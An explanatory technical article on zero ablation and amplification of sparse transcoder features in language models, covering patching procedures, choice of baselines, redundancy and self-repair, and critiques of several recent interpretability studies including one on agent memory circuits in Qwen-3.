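# Zero ablation and amplification of sparse features in language models, with effects measured by token probability

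## Sparse features and what it means to intervene on one

Feature ablation and feature amplification are experimental methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher picks one internal signal of a language model, called a feature, changes its strength while the model processes a text, and measures how the probability of a particular next word changes. Ablation sets the feature's strength to zero, while amplification multiplies it, often by five. If ablating the feature lowers the word's probability, that is evidence that the feature helped to produce the word.

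Intervening on a sparse feature follows the logic of any controlled experiment. But the variable being changed is unfamiliar, and several difficulties in interpreting the results come from how the change is introduced into the model.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 1,024 entries in Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, and 5,120 in Qwen-3 14B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 28 in the smaller model and 40 in the larger. Each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result to the vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to this total, a contribution stays in it unless a later one cancels it. Anything a researcher adds also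 reaches every later layer.

A layer has two parts, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and attention. The MLP works on one token position at a time, applying a nonlinear function to the residual vector and adding the output to the stream. Attention moves information between positions, and interpretability researchers split it into two halves, called QK and OV. QK compares a "query" vector at the reading position with a "key" vector at each earlier position to compute the attention pattern, a set of weights that fix how much each position reads from each earlier one. OV (for "output" and "value") determines what information moves. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and, a sentence later, breaks off after the word "Aunt". QK puts the weight on the earlier "Sally", and OV carries the name forward. With the pattern fixed, the OV step is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. The QK step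 is not linear, which is why experimenters often hold the pattern fixed while they change features.

After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual vector with that token's "unembedding" vector. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter.

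### Transcoders and their errors

Individual MLP neurons make poor units for an explanation because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers address this by training a second network, a sparse dictionary, that re-expresses the model's internal vectors in a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once.

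The kind of dictionary that matters here is the transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that introduces an open-source library of that name, write it in two lines:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input and h̃′ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's true output h′. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec are learned in training. The function f keeps every entry of z non-negative; the most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, which measures how strongly that feature is present at that token position. Most entries are zero on any given input. Each feature also has a decoder vector, its column of W_dec, which is the direction in which the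 feature changes the transcoder's output. That output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus the constant b_dec.

The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features at every layer, which is 160 times the width of the residual stream in the 0.6B model and 32 times the width in the 14B model. Across all layers, the 0.6B model has about 4.6 million features and the 14B model has about 6.6 million. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and at the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the largest dot product with its decoder vector. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 14B a prompt ending "Someone who handles financial records is" and found that features for *accountant* were active before the model had produced the article "an". Such a label is an interpretation, and the same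 feature may also fire on text that has nothing to do with accountants.

The sparse autoencoder, which is better known than the transcoder, reconstructs its own input vectors. A transcoder instead spans the MLP's nonlinear step by predicting the MLP's output from its input, so researchers can calculate how one feature contributes to the next.

No transcoder reproduces its MLP perfectly. The error term e is whatever it misses:

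h′ = W_dec z + b_dec + e

This remainder can be large. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, a variant whose features write to all later layers as well as their own. Their largest dictionaries left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% in an 18-layer research model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error term contains no features, so nobody can label it, and on unusual inputs it can outweigh everything else. When they traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node.

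### Why a traced circuit still needs a test

Replacing every MLP in a model with its transcoder produces a replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original but considerably less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model for the 18-layer model picked the same top token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, where the original was right with more than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

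To match the original model more closely, researchers build a local replacement model for one prompt at a time. They record the error term at every layer and position, add it back in, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. On that prompt, the local replacement model's output matches the original's exactly. Every step apart from f itself is linear, so researchers can compute exactly how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to each logit. These contributions form an attribution graph. The literature calls a pruned version of this graph, with the important features labelled, a circuit. Each edge in the graph is the source feature's activation times a weight, which is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the target.

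This exact arithmetic describes the local replacement model. Its output matches the original model's because the errors were added back in, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute it the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. In one of their examples, the model is asked to complete an analogy from Zagreb and Croatia to Copenhagen. A per-layer transcoder (one dictionary per MLP, the kind used for Qwen-3) shows a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapses the chain into features at layer 1. Both can lead to the same answer, but at most one of them has the model's causal structure.

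To measure how far the two models diverge, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, with larger errors in the size of the effects than in their direction. The graphs were still a decent guide. A feature's computed influence on a later feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on that later feature when the researchers ablated the earlier one in the underlying model. The graphs are therefore accurate enough to generate hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need to be tested by experiment.

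An older reason for experimenting is that finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. This would hold even with perfect transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen apply the point to planning. A simple classifier could read off the future outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but nobody would say that the model plans. They therefore accept a feature as part of a plan only if it causes the later word.

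Ablating every active feature would require a separate run of the model for each one, and a prompt activates many features. A single backward pass from a target gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target, so researchers use the graph to select features and then check those features by intervening on them.

### The patching procedure

An intervention on a transcoder feature goes like this:

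1. Run the original model on the prompt up to the MLP of the chosen layer, take the MLP's input h at the chosen token position, and compute the activations z.
2. Copy z to z′ and change the entry for the chosen feature.
3. Compute the difference W_dec(z′ − z) and add it to the MLP's true output.
4. Let the rest of the model run, and read off the new probabilities.

The transcoder serves here as a measuring device and a source of directions. It never takes over the MLP's job. Writing out the patched output shows what this buys:

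h′ + W_dec(z′ − z) = (W_dec z + b_dec + e) + W_dec z′ − W_dec z = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e

The old features cancel, the edited ones take their place, and e stays the same. Replacing the MLP's output with the transcoder's edited output would have removed e as well as making the edit, so the measured effect would have combined both changes. In step 4 the later layers use their real MLPs, so nothing is lost there either.

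When the experimenter multiplies one feature's activation by a scaling factor s and leaves the other features unchanged, the patch is (s − 1) times the original activation times the feature's decoder vector. A factor of 0 ablates the feature, 1 changes nothing, −1 reverses the sign of its activation, and 5 amplifies it.

Suppose a toy feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of the target token, the token whose probability the experimenter measures. (The 0.5 is the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with the token's unembedding vector, ignoring normalisation.) The feature then contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the logit, and scaling it by s changes the logit by s − 1. Suppose also that the rest of the MLP's output adds 0.7 (0.4 from other features and the constant, and 0.3 from the error term), so that the MLP's whole output adds 1.7.

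Halving the activation with the patch lowers the logit by 0.5, so the MLP's contribution falls from 1.7 to 1.2. If the experimenter had substituted the transcoder's output for the MLP's, the contribution would have fallen to 0.9. The experimenter would then have attributed a drop of 0.8 to the feature, although 0.3 of it came from omitting the error term.

Unlike any real feature, the toy feature affects the logit only directly. A real feature's decoder vector also enters the inputs of later MLPs and attention layers, and part of its effect, sometimes most of it, comes through those layers.

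Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggested that the model first works out the state and then its capital. To test this, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set a group of California features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. That was presumably their value on the Oakland prompt, since multiplying a value of zero on the Dallas prompt would have no effect. Austin's probability fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and Sacramento became the most likely answer at 0.303. Any sufficiently rough disturbance might have displaced Austin, but it probably wouldn't have favored the capital of the state whose features the experimenters had put in.

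Editing features in several layers at once is more complicated, because an edit in an early layer can change the activation of a feature that the experimenter means to set in a later one. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, which blocks these effects within the range of layers being edited. The circuit-tracer library offers that method and two others, and its default, iterative patching, allows the effects. Two studies that both report "zero ablation of ten features" may therefore have performed slightly different interventions.

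### A case with three memory operations

The fullest published example of a protocol that combines zero ablation, amplification, frozen attention and token probability comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Its main test system is mem0, an open-source memory framework, and the paper divides mem0's work into three operations. Write extracts facts from a conversation. Manage compares a new fact with a stored one and chooses whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. Read answers a question from the facts that a search has retrieved. Each operation is a separate run of the model with its own prompt, and a mistake in any of them can lead to the same fluent wrong answer. In one example, Qwen-3 0.6B overwrites a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference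 for hiking, and the format of its output looks normal.

The study aims to identify which features carry out each operation, and at what model size those features start to matter. It uses four Qwen-3 models (0.6B, 4B, 8B and 14B), with a smaller replication on Google's Gemma-3 and a second memory framework, A-MEM. The prompts come from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Each prompt ends with the opening of a structured reply, so the next token has to start a fact, name a Manage decision, or start an answer. The target token is the model's own top prediction at that point.

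For each operation and model size, they compute 200 attribution graphs, one per prompt, and use 70% of them to find features that recur across prompts. The ten that recur most often become the circuit features for the causal test. On the remaining 60 prompts, they set these ten features to zero in one run and multiply them by five in another, then compare each result with the same intervention on randomly chosen active features. They keep attention patterns frozen throughout. The transcoders and the held-out split follow Hanna and Ameisen, who had already scaled the planning features by zero and five.

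Two aspects of this design affect how far the results generalize. Mao and colleagues keep only prompts on which a separate judge model, Qwen-3 32B, marked the operation as correct, so the ten features and the 60 prompts that test them all come from successful runs. Since the 0.6B model succeeds less often than the 14B, its 200 prompts are probably easier. The available transcoders also differ by model size, with a sparser variant at 0.6B and 14B and a standard variant at 4B and 8B, so any comparison across model sizes is partly a comparison across transcoders.

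It is also unclear which model they intervened on. In one part of the appendix, they patch W_dec(z′ − z) into the MLP's output during the forward pass, which is the procedure described above. In another, they describe intervening "on the replacement model". If this means that transcoders replaced the later MLPs, the results show how the replacement model responds, and the test is much less informative, because the graphs used to choose the ten features also came from a replacement model.

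The more likely explanation is the software's naming. In circuit-tracer, `ReplacementModel` is the object that bundles the original model with its transcoders, and users intervene by calling one of its methods. Hanna and Ameisen ran their interventions through the same library and describe them as additions to the MLP's output in the model's own forward pass. Mao and colleagues cite the library for their circuit tracing and give the same formula.

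They do not say whether the replacement models included error terms, and their accuracy figures do not make this clear. Across the four sizes, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. With error terms, the agreement should be complete, apart from rounding. Without them, it would be strikingly better than the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues got, though that result came from a different model and from prompts chosen to be hard.

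If the interventions were run on Qwen-3 itself, which is the more likely reading, the reported changes in probability describe that model's behavior on these prompts with attention held fixed. If they were run on an approximation of Qwen-3, the changes describe the approximation, whose responses diverge further from the original's with every layer between the edit and the output. This divergence would affect some types of feature more than others. In the 8B model, 27 of the 30 most recurrent Write features and 26 of the 30 Read features are in the last five of 36 layers, where there is little computation left in which the two models could diverge. Only 17 of the 30 Manage features are in those layers, so the Manage results depend more on which model was used.

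## Zero ablation: removing a feature

Zero ablation sets a feature's activation to zero at one point in the model. Mao and colleagues specify the point by layer l, token position p and feature number f, and write the operation as

z(l, p, f) ← 0

The patch is −z times the feature's decoder vector, which removes exactly the feature's contribution to the residual stream at that position. Ablating the toy feature, which has an activation of 2 and adds 0.5 to the target token's logit per unit of activation, lowers the logit by 1.0. The feature keeps its activation at every other position unless the researcher ablates it there too.

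Zero ablation tests whether an output on a particular prompt depends on the feature. It does not show whether the feature could produce the output alone or would matter on a different prompt. Zeroing a feature can also raise the output's probability, because some features suppress an answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing one feature raised that to 0.403, while zeroing another, which their feature-discovery method had ranked first for the task, barely changed it. (They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but the operation is the same.) They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

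The tokens that replace the lost answer are often more informative than the loss itself. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ablated whole groups of features in Gemma-2 2B, each made by linking features in adjacent layers whose activations rose and fell together across the prompt. Before ablation, the model answered "Beijing" with 97% probability when asked for the capital of China. After they zeroed a group associated with China, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so the model still named a capital, but of the wrong country. When they instead zeroed a group associated with capital cities, the top token was "the" at 12%, followed by "China" and "Beijing" at under 7% each.

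This result is neater than a drop in one probability, but some of that is due to selection. For the country questions, Deng and colleagues chose groups partly by looking for ablations that changed the output this neatly. They also replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which drops the error term. Dropping it could explain part of the change, although it is hard to see why that would favor European capitals.

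### Why zero is a reasonable baseline

Ablating part of a network means replacing its output, and the measured effect depends on both the part and the replacement. Zero can be an unusual output for a neuron or an attention head. A head's average output over ordinary text is usually not zero, and the later layers were trained with that average present. Zeroing the head removes whatever it computed for this prompt, but also shifts the residual stream to values that rarely occur. This shift may make the model's predictions worse even if they didn't depend on the removed information.

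A sparse feature is usually zero. Deng and colleagues kept only features that are active on at most 1% of tokens in a large corpus, so the later layers receive each feature at zero on at least 99% of those tokens. Zeroing one feature also leaves the rest of the MLP's output in place, so it disturbs the model much less than zeroing the whole MLP.

Zero ablation has several alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts. Resample ablation uses the value from a randomly chosen text. An interchange intervention uses the value from a prompt the researcher has paired with the original, such as the same question about a different country. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss. They reasoned that a replacement can do harm both by deleting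 information and by giving later layers misleading input, and that the best constant minimizes the second kind of harm.

How much the choice matters depends on where the replacement value comes from. Suppose the toy feature is active on 1% of tokens in general text, with an average activation of 2 on those tokens, and on every prompt of the task under study, where its average activation is 1.8.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in the logit |
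|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.0 |
| Mean over general text | 0.02 | −0.99 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Random draw from general text | 0 in 99 draws out of 100 | −1.0 in those draws |
| Interchange with a typical prompt of the same task | 1.8 | −0.1 |

The methods give nearly the same result when the reference is general text, but the measured effect is ten times smaller when the reference is the task's own prompts. This is because the replacement preserves whatever those prompts have in common. Optimal ablation would presumably behave the same way, with a best constant near zero over general text and near 1.8 over the task's prompts.

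This matters for a study like Mao and colleagues', which found three features in the last layer of Qwen-3 4B that are active on all the Write prompts it traced. Mean ablation over Write prompts would leave most of those features' contribution in place, so a feature that every Write operation needs could appear unnecessary.

Interchange replaces a feature's activation on one prompt with its activation on a paired prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange by default and treats zero ablation as a variant. Suppose the question about China's capital is paired with the same question about Nigeria. Features for "capital city" should be about equally active on both prompts, so interchanging them should change almost nothing, whereas zeroing a group of them lowered the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to under 7%. Interchange can also switch on a Nigeria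 feature that was inactive on the China prompt, which zero ablation cannot do. The two methods should therefore rank features differently by importance, and neither ranking would be wrong. Interchange is better for finding what distinguishes two prompts, while zero ablation is better for testing whether the model's answer depends on a feature at all.

The argument for zero doesn't hold for features that are active on a large share of tokens, since zero is not their usual value. In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues found that ablating such features produced incoherent text. Even when zero is a feature's usual value, it can be unusual in a particular context. A China feature is zero on most text, but probably not on the word "China" when everything else the model has computed about China is still in the residual stream. Zeroing ten related features together makes the combination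 even more unusual. No baseline fully avoids this problem, because any replacement that differs from the model's own value will conflict with something else in the prompt.

### Choosing which features to ablate

Attribution graphs are one source of candidates for ablation. Another common source is features whose activations correlate with the behavior of interest. Guo and colleagues prove that these correlations cannot in general determine what an ablation will do. Natural prompts show the model's output only for the combinations of activations they produce. Two functions could agree on all of those combinations but give different outputs when an edit creates a new combination, and analyzing the original data could not tell them apart.

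The gradient supplies the missing information. It measures how fast the output changes as the residual stream moves in each direction. Multiplying it by the edit gives an estimate of the ablation's effect:

estimated effect = −(activation) × (change in output per unit of activation)

For the toy feature, the estimate is −2 × 0.5 = −1.0, which is exact because the feature acts linearly. One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature on a prompt.

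Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with actual single-feature ablations in four models, using one layer and one autoencoder per model. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right direction 91–97% of the time, while a linear probe (a regression of the output on the feature's score) did so only 17–35% of the time. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as a miss. The probe used only the final token position, where many of the features were never active. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, between 29% and 37% of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect while the probe predicted essentially none.

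Averaging a feature's activation and its effect per unit before multiplying them causes a different error. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on half the prompts, where each unit adds 0.5 to the logit. On the other half, it is inactive and its effect per unit is zero. Ablating it lowers the logit by 1.0 on the first half, for an average of 0.5 across all prompts. But the average activation is 1 and the average effect per unit is 0.25, so their product is 0.25. The missing 0.25 is the covariance between the two, which is positive because the feature is active only on the prompts where it affects the logit. Guo and colleagues found that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of their selected features, so one has to multiply the two quantities on each prompt before averaging.

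They then used each method to choose up to ten features per task and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient for every model and task.

Mao and colleagues choose features less directly, by taking the ten that recur most often. Attribution graphs retain features for their influence, so recurrence is related to effect, but the ten most recurrent features may not be the ten with the largest effects. For instance, a feature that responds to the prompt's fixed format could recur on every prompt.

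### Why a null result does not prove irrelevance

If zeroing a feature doesn't change the target token's probability, the model may not use the feature, but there are several other possible explanations.

The simplest reason an ablation may have no effect is that the feature was already inactive. The patch is then zero times the decoder vector, so the output doesn't change. A feature that is inactive at the last token may have been active several words earlier, so the researcher has to specify the position. Guo and colleagues ablate at every position except the first to avoid missing such features.

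Including prompts where a feature is inactive also shrinks the average effect of ablating it. In Qwen-3 8B, Write and Read share a cluster of features around layer 34 that Mao and colleagues call a hub. The hub appears in 45 of the 60 held-out Write graphs. If ablating it does nothing on the other 15 prompts, an average over all 60 understates its effect on the 45 by a quarter.

Redundancy is a harder problem, because ablating features one at a time can hide their effect. Suppose features A and B each have an activation of 1, and a later feature with activation ReLU(1 − A − B) lowers the target's logit by 2 per unit. With A and B both active, the later feature is at ReLU(−1) = 0. Ablating either one alone leaves it at ReLU(0) = 0, but ablating both raises it to 1, and the logit falls by 2. From single ablations, neither feature would appear to matter, though at least one must be active to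 keep the logit from falling. The gradient wouldn't reveal this either, because the later feature starts well below its threshold, where small changes to A and B have no effect on it.

Sparse dictionaries seem likely to create such cases, because they can split one concept across several features. Deng and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they tried to change Gemma-2 2B's answers to questions about countries by ablating features for the original answer and amplifying features for another. With whole groups of features, they succeeded 96% of the time when changing the country, 93% when changing the question and 90% when changing both. When they used only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect, the success rates were 83%, 83% and 75%. Each attempt combined ablation with amplification, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the shortfall came from features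 that the ablation left in place.

Testing exhaustively for redundancy quickly becomes impractical. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account of n components requires an intervention on every subset, or 2^n runs of the model, which is over a million runs for twenty features. Their method instead learns scores that rank the components. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components at their original values, and moves the rest toward their values on the paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. This method searches for small sets of components that are enough to produce the answer, whereas ablating a few features tests whether the model can still give the answer without them.

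Their results also show that a local gradient that predicts the direction of a single ablation well can be a poor guide when most of the features change together. They scored each method by how often the model still preferred the original answer with only the top-ranked components kept, averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale. For autoencoder features in Llama-3.1 8B on an addition task, the gradient at the original prompt scored 0.24, and averaging the gradient along the path between the two prompts raised the score to 0.46.

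Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that when an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer took over part of its effect. Some late MLPs normally suppress the leading token, and this suppression weakened after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so there was no obvious reason for it to learn to cope with missing parts.

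*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar self-repair across several model families when single attention heads were ablated. The repair was usually partial, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcompensated. Some of it came from the final normalization step, which rescales the residual vector. Removing one contribution can shorten the vector, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions.

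These studies ablated attention layers and heads, but the late MLPs and the normalisation step should respond similarly to a missing feature. Suppose a late MLP subtracts 0.3 from the target's logit for every 1.0 that earlier layers add. Ablating the toy feature removes its 1.0 and the 0.3 the MLP subtracted in response, so the logit falls by only 0.7. The researcher can detect this by comparing the total change in the logit with the feature's direct contribution, computed from its decoder vector. Freezing the attention patterns prevents repair through redirected attention, but the late MLPs can still respond.

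Finally, the information may not be in any feature. If a researcher zeroed every feature in a layer, the MLP's output would still contain b_dec and the error term e. In the toy example, e adds 0.3 to the logit, and no feature ablation can remove it. A search through the features could therefore find nothing even in a layer the model needs. Arora and colleagues give the error term its own attribution score, which at least shows its importance. Another check would be to mean-ablate the whole MLP output. If that has a large effect but ablating all the active features has a small one, the error term is probably the reason. Attention heads can also carry the information, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge by defining "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution within the MLP pathway they traced.

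### Ablating more features at a time

Mao and colleagues looked for redundancy by ablating larger sets of features. They zeroed the 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 most recurrent Write features and measured the causal gap each time, which is the difference between the average probability change from zeroing those features and the average change from zeroing random ones.

| Model | 5 features | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
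|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | .544 | .697 | .729 | .702 | .721 |
| Qwen-3 8B | .131 | .224 | .260 | .297 | .358 |
| Qwen-3 14B | .287 | .351 | .383 | .426 | .410 |

In the 4B model, ten features account for nearly the whole effect, and another 90 add only 0.024. In the 8B model, the gap grows at every step and ends 60% larger than it was with ten features. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger models still perform Write but distribute it over more features.

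The 8B results support this. The gap with 100 features is .358, above the 95% confidence interval for ten features (.131 to .318). The 14B results are much less convincing. The gap falls from .426 to .410 at the last step, although Mao and colleagues describe it as still growing, and both values are inside the ten-feature interval (.271 to .432). The top ten features produce 86% of the 100-feature gap at 14B, compared with 63% at 8B, so by this measure the effect is more concentrated in the larger model and does not spread out steadily as models grow.

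Some of the pattern may come from the transcoders, since the sparser variant used at 14B should represent the same computation with fewer features. Mao and colleagues provide evidence of this from Gemma-3 4B. When they kept the model fixed and switched to a dictionary with more features active at once, the ten-feature Write gap fell from .29 to .20. The comparison between Qwen-3 4B and 8B is cleaner because both use the same variant.

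Redundancy among the traced features explains only a small part of the difference between the 4B and 8B models. The 4B gap exceeds the 8B gap by .473 with ten features and by .363 with 100. The rest of the difference could come from features outside the top 100, the error terms, attention, or compensation by later layers. Also, when a model is very confident in its answer, the answer's logit can fall a good deal before its probability changes much.

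The table omits the 0.6B model, where a larger ablation was most needed. Zeroing the ten most recurrent Write features in that model raised the target's probability by .008 on average, compared with .004 for random features. For Read features, the increases were .014 and .002. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that Write and Read circuits become detectable only at 4B. But the prompts all came from successful runs, so something in the model was producing the right token.

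Redundancy may explain why ablating the ten features had little effect. The top 30 Write features are scattered over ten layers without being concentrated in any of them, so removing ten would be expected to change little. Inactivity is an unlikely explanation, since the most recurrent Write features appear in all 200 graphs. The Read features respond only to format tokens, so ranking by recurrence may have selected features for what the prompts share and missed those that represent the answer. The result shows that the 0.6B model can do without these ten features. It remains unclear whether the model relies on other features instead, and ablating 100 would have been a straightforward way to find out.

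In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues set a larger group of Write and Read features to zero in the full memory system and measured fact recall. Recall fell from .900 to .240 at 8B but rose from .922 to .968 at 14B. They attribute the rise to the features being individually redundant, but if other features were doing the same job, recall should have stayed the same. Ablating random features changed recall by less than one percentage point, so the improvement seems to be specific to the features they chose. A simpler explanation is that those features were slightly interfering with recall, like the feature that suppressed "Turkish".

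## Amplification: multiplying a feature's activation by k

Amplification multiplies a feature's activation by a number k greater than 1 at one point in the model:

z(l, p, f) ← k · z(l, p, f)

To multiply a feature's activation z by k, the experimenter adds (k − 1)z times the feature's decoder vector to the MLP's output. With k = 5, the toy feature's activation goes from 2 to 10. The experimenter therefore adds 8 times the decoder vector, which raises the target token's logit by 8 × 0.5 = 4.0.

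Amplification tests the effect of making a feature stronger, while ablation tests whether the model depends on it. A feature may raise the probability of the right word but be too weak on a particular prompt to make that word the model's answer. Ablating the feature there would reveal little, because the answer is already wrong, but amplifying it might correct the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen designed their planning experiment around this difference. They ablated planning features on prompts that a model got right, and multiplied them by five on prompts that it got wrong. When the correct article was "an", as in the accountant prompt, amplification made "an" much more likely. This worked even in Qwen-3 4B and 8B, which often predict "a" by mistake, so the mechanism seems to be present in these models but too weak. When the correct article was "a", amplification did almost nothing, perhaps because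 "a" is so much more common that the models can predict it without planning.

The amplification was then repeated with the model's other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Under this condition, amplification lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the earlier benefit had therefore come through later features that respond to the planning features, such as those that promote "an".

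### One scale for ablation, reversal and amplification

Ablation, reversal and amplification differ only in the scaling factor s, and the size of the patch is always proportional to s − 1. Reversal pushes the model away from whatever the feature normally promotes. For the toy feature:

| Scaling factor | Operation | New activation | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | Strong reversal | −8 | −5.0 |
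| −1 | Reversal | −2 | −2.0 |
| 0 | Ablation | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | No change | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Doubling | 4 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 5-times amplification | 10 | +4.0 |

Multiplying a feature's activation by five changes it four times as much as ablation does, in the opposite direction. Doubling the activation changes it by the same amount as ablation. Suppose ablating a feature lowers a logit by 1.0 and multiplying its activation by five raises the logit by 2.0. Amplification has the larger raw effect, but only half the effect of ablation per unit of change in the scaling factor (0.5 against 1.0).

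Dividing the logit change by k − 1 makes it comparable across values of k, as long as the model responds roughly linearly. This works less well for probabilities, because a probability close to 1 can hardly rise, whatever k is.

Researchers express the scaling factor differently. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, a study of image-generating models, use the scale above and call the factor α. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also use α, but for the multiple of the feature's contribution that they subtract. Their α = 1 is ablation, α = 2 is reversal, and α = 4, which a reader could mistake for fourfold amplification, is a scaling factor of −3. Ameisen and colleagues call a scaling factor of −1 an "inhibition factor of 1."

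### Clamping and adding a vector

Two other interventions strengthen a feature. Clamping sets its activation to a fixed value c, whatever its original value z, so the patch is (c − z) times the decoder vector. Steering adds the same vector to the residual stream at every chosen position, regardless of the feature's activation. This steering vector may be a feature's decoder vector or a direction from another source.

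The three interventions can be set to have the same effect at one activation value, but their effects differ at every other value. The table compares their effects on the toy feature's logit contribution at positions where its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 4.

| Original activation | Multiply by 5 | Clamp to 10 | Add 8 decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +5.0 | +4.0 |
| 1 | +2.0 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
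| 2 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 4 | +8.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |

Multiplication cannot switch on an inactive feature, because k times zero is zero, but clamping or adding a vector can. Multiplication preserves the pattern of where the feature is active and exaggerates it, while clamping erases that pattern. Multiplication and clamping are equivalent only for ablation, where both set the activation to zero.

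*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) made clamping widely known. Anthropic researchers clamped sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet while it was writing. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge well above its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Multiplying the feature's activation could not have done this on a prompt where the feature was inactive.

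The same limitation affects how to read the planning results. Hanna and Ameisen found that the 4B and 8B models have far fewer active planning features when they fail on "an" prompts than when they succeed, and that the smallest models seldom have any. Amplification helped larger models slightly more, which may be partly because they had more active features to multiply.

Researchers have to clamp a feature or add to its activation to introduce a concept that is absent from a prompt, although they sometimes describe this as multiplying. In an experiment on rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3, then inserted rhyme features from a different couplet at seven times their activation in that couplet. The first step is a true multiplication, but the second is a clamp because the value comes from another text. The larger models then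 produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhyming without intervention.

A multiplier also tends to be more selective than an added vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested one on Gemma 3 27B, using neurons instead of transcoder features. They gave the model impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong, until many of its replies expressed distress. They identified 41 neurons related to apology and distress and multiplied those neurons' output weights by −4, which is equivalent to multiplying their activations by −4 at every token of every prompt. The share of conversations that a judge model rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on the general benchmarks MMLU and TruthfulQA stayed the same to three decimal places.

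Part of this selectivity may come from the multiplication itself. Multiplying an activation close to zero by −4 leaves it close to zero, so the edit does little on unrelated text, where the neuron is barely active. Adding a fixed vector would instead shift the model's activations by the same amount on every token.

### How large k should be

If k is too small, the effect of amplifying one feature can be hard to detect when other features have the same effect. Suppose ten features represent a concept and each adds 0.1 to the target's logit. Doubling one of them adds only another 0.1, while doubling all ten adds 1.0. The experimenter can amplify the whole group or use a larger k on one feature, but a larger k takes that feature's activation further from its normal range.

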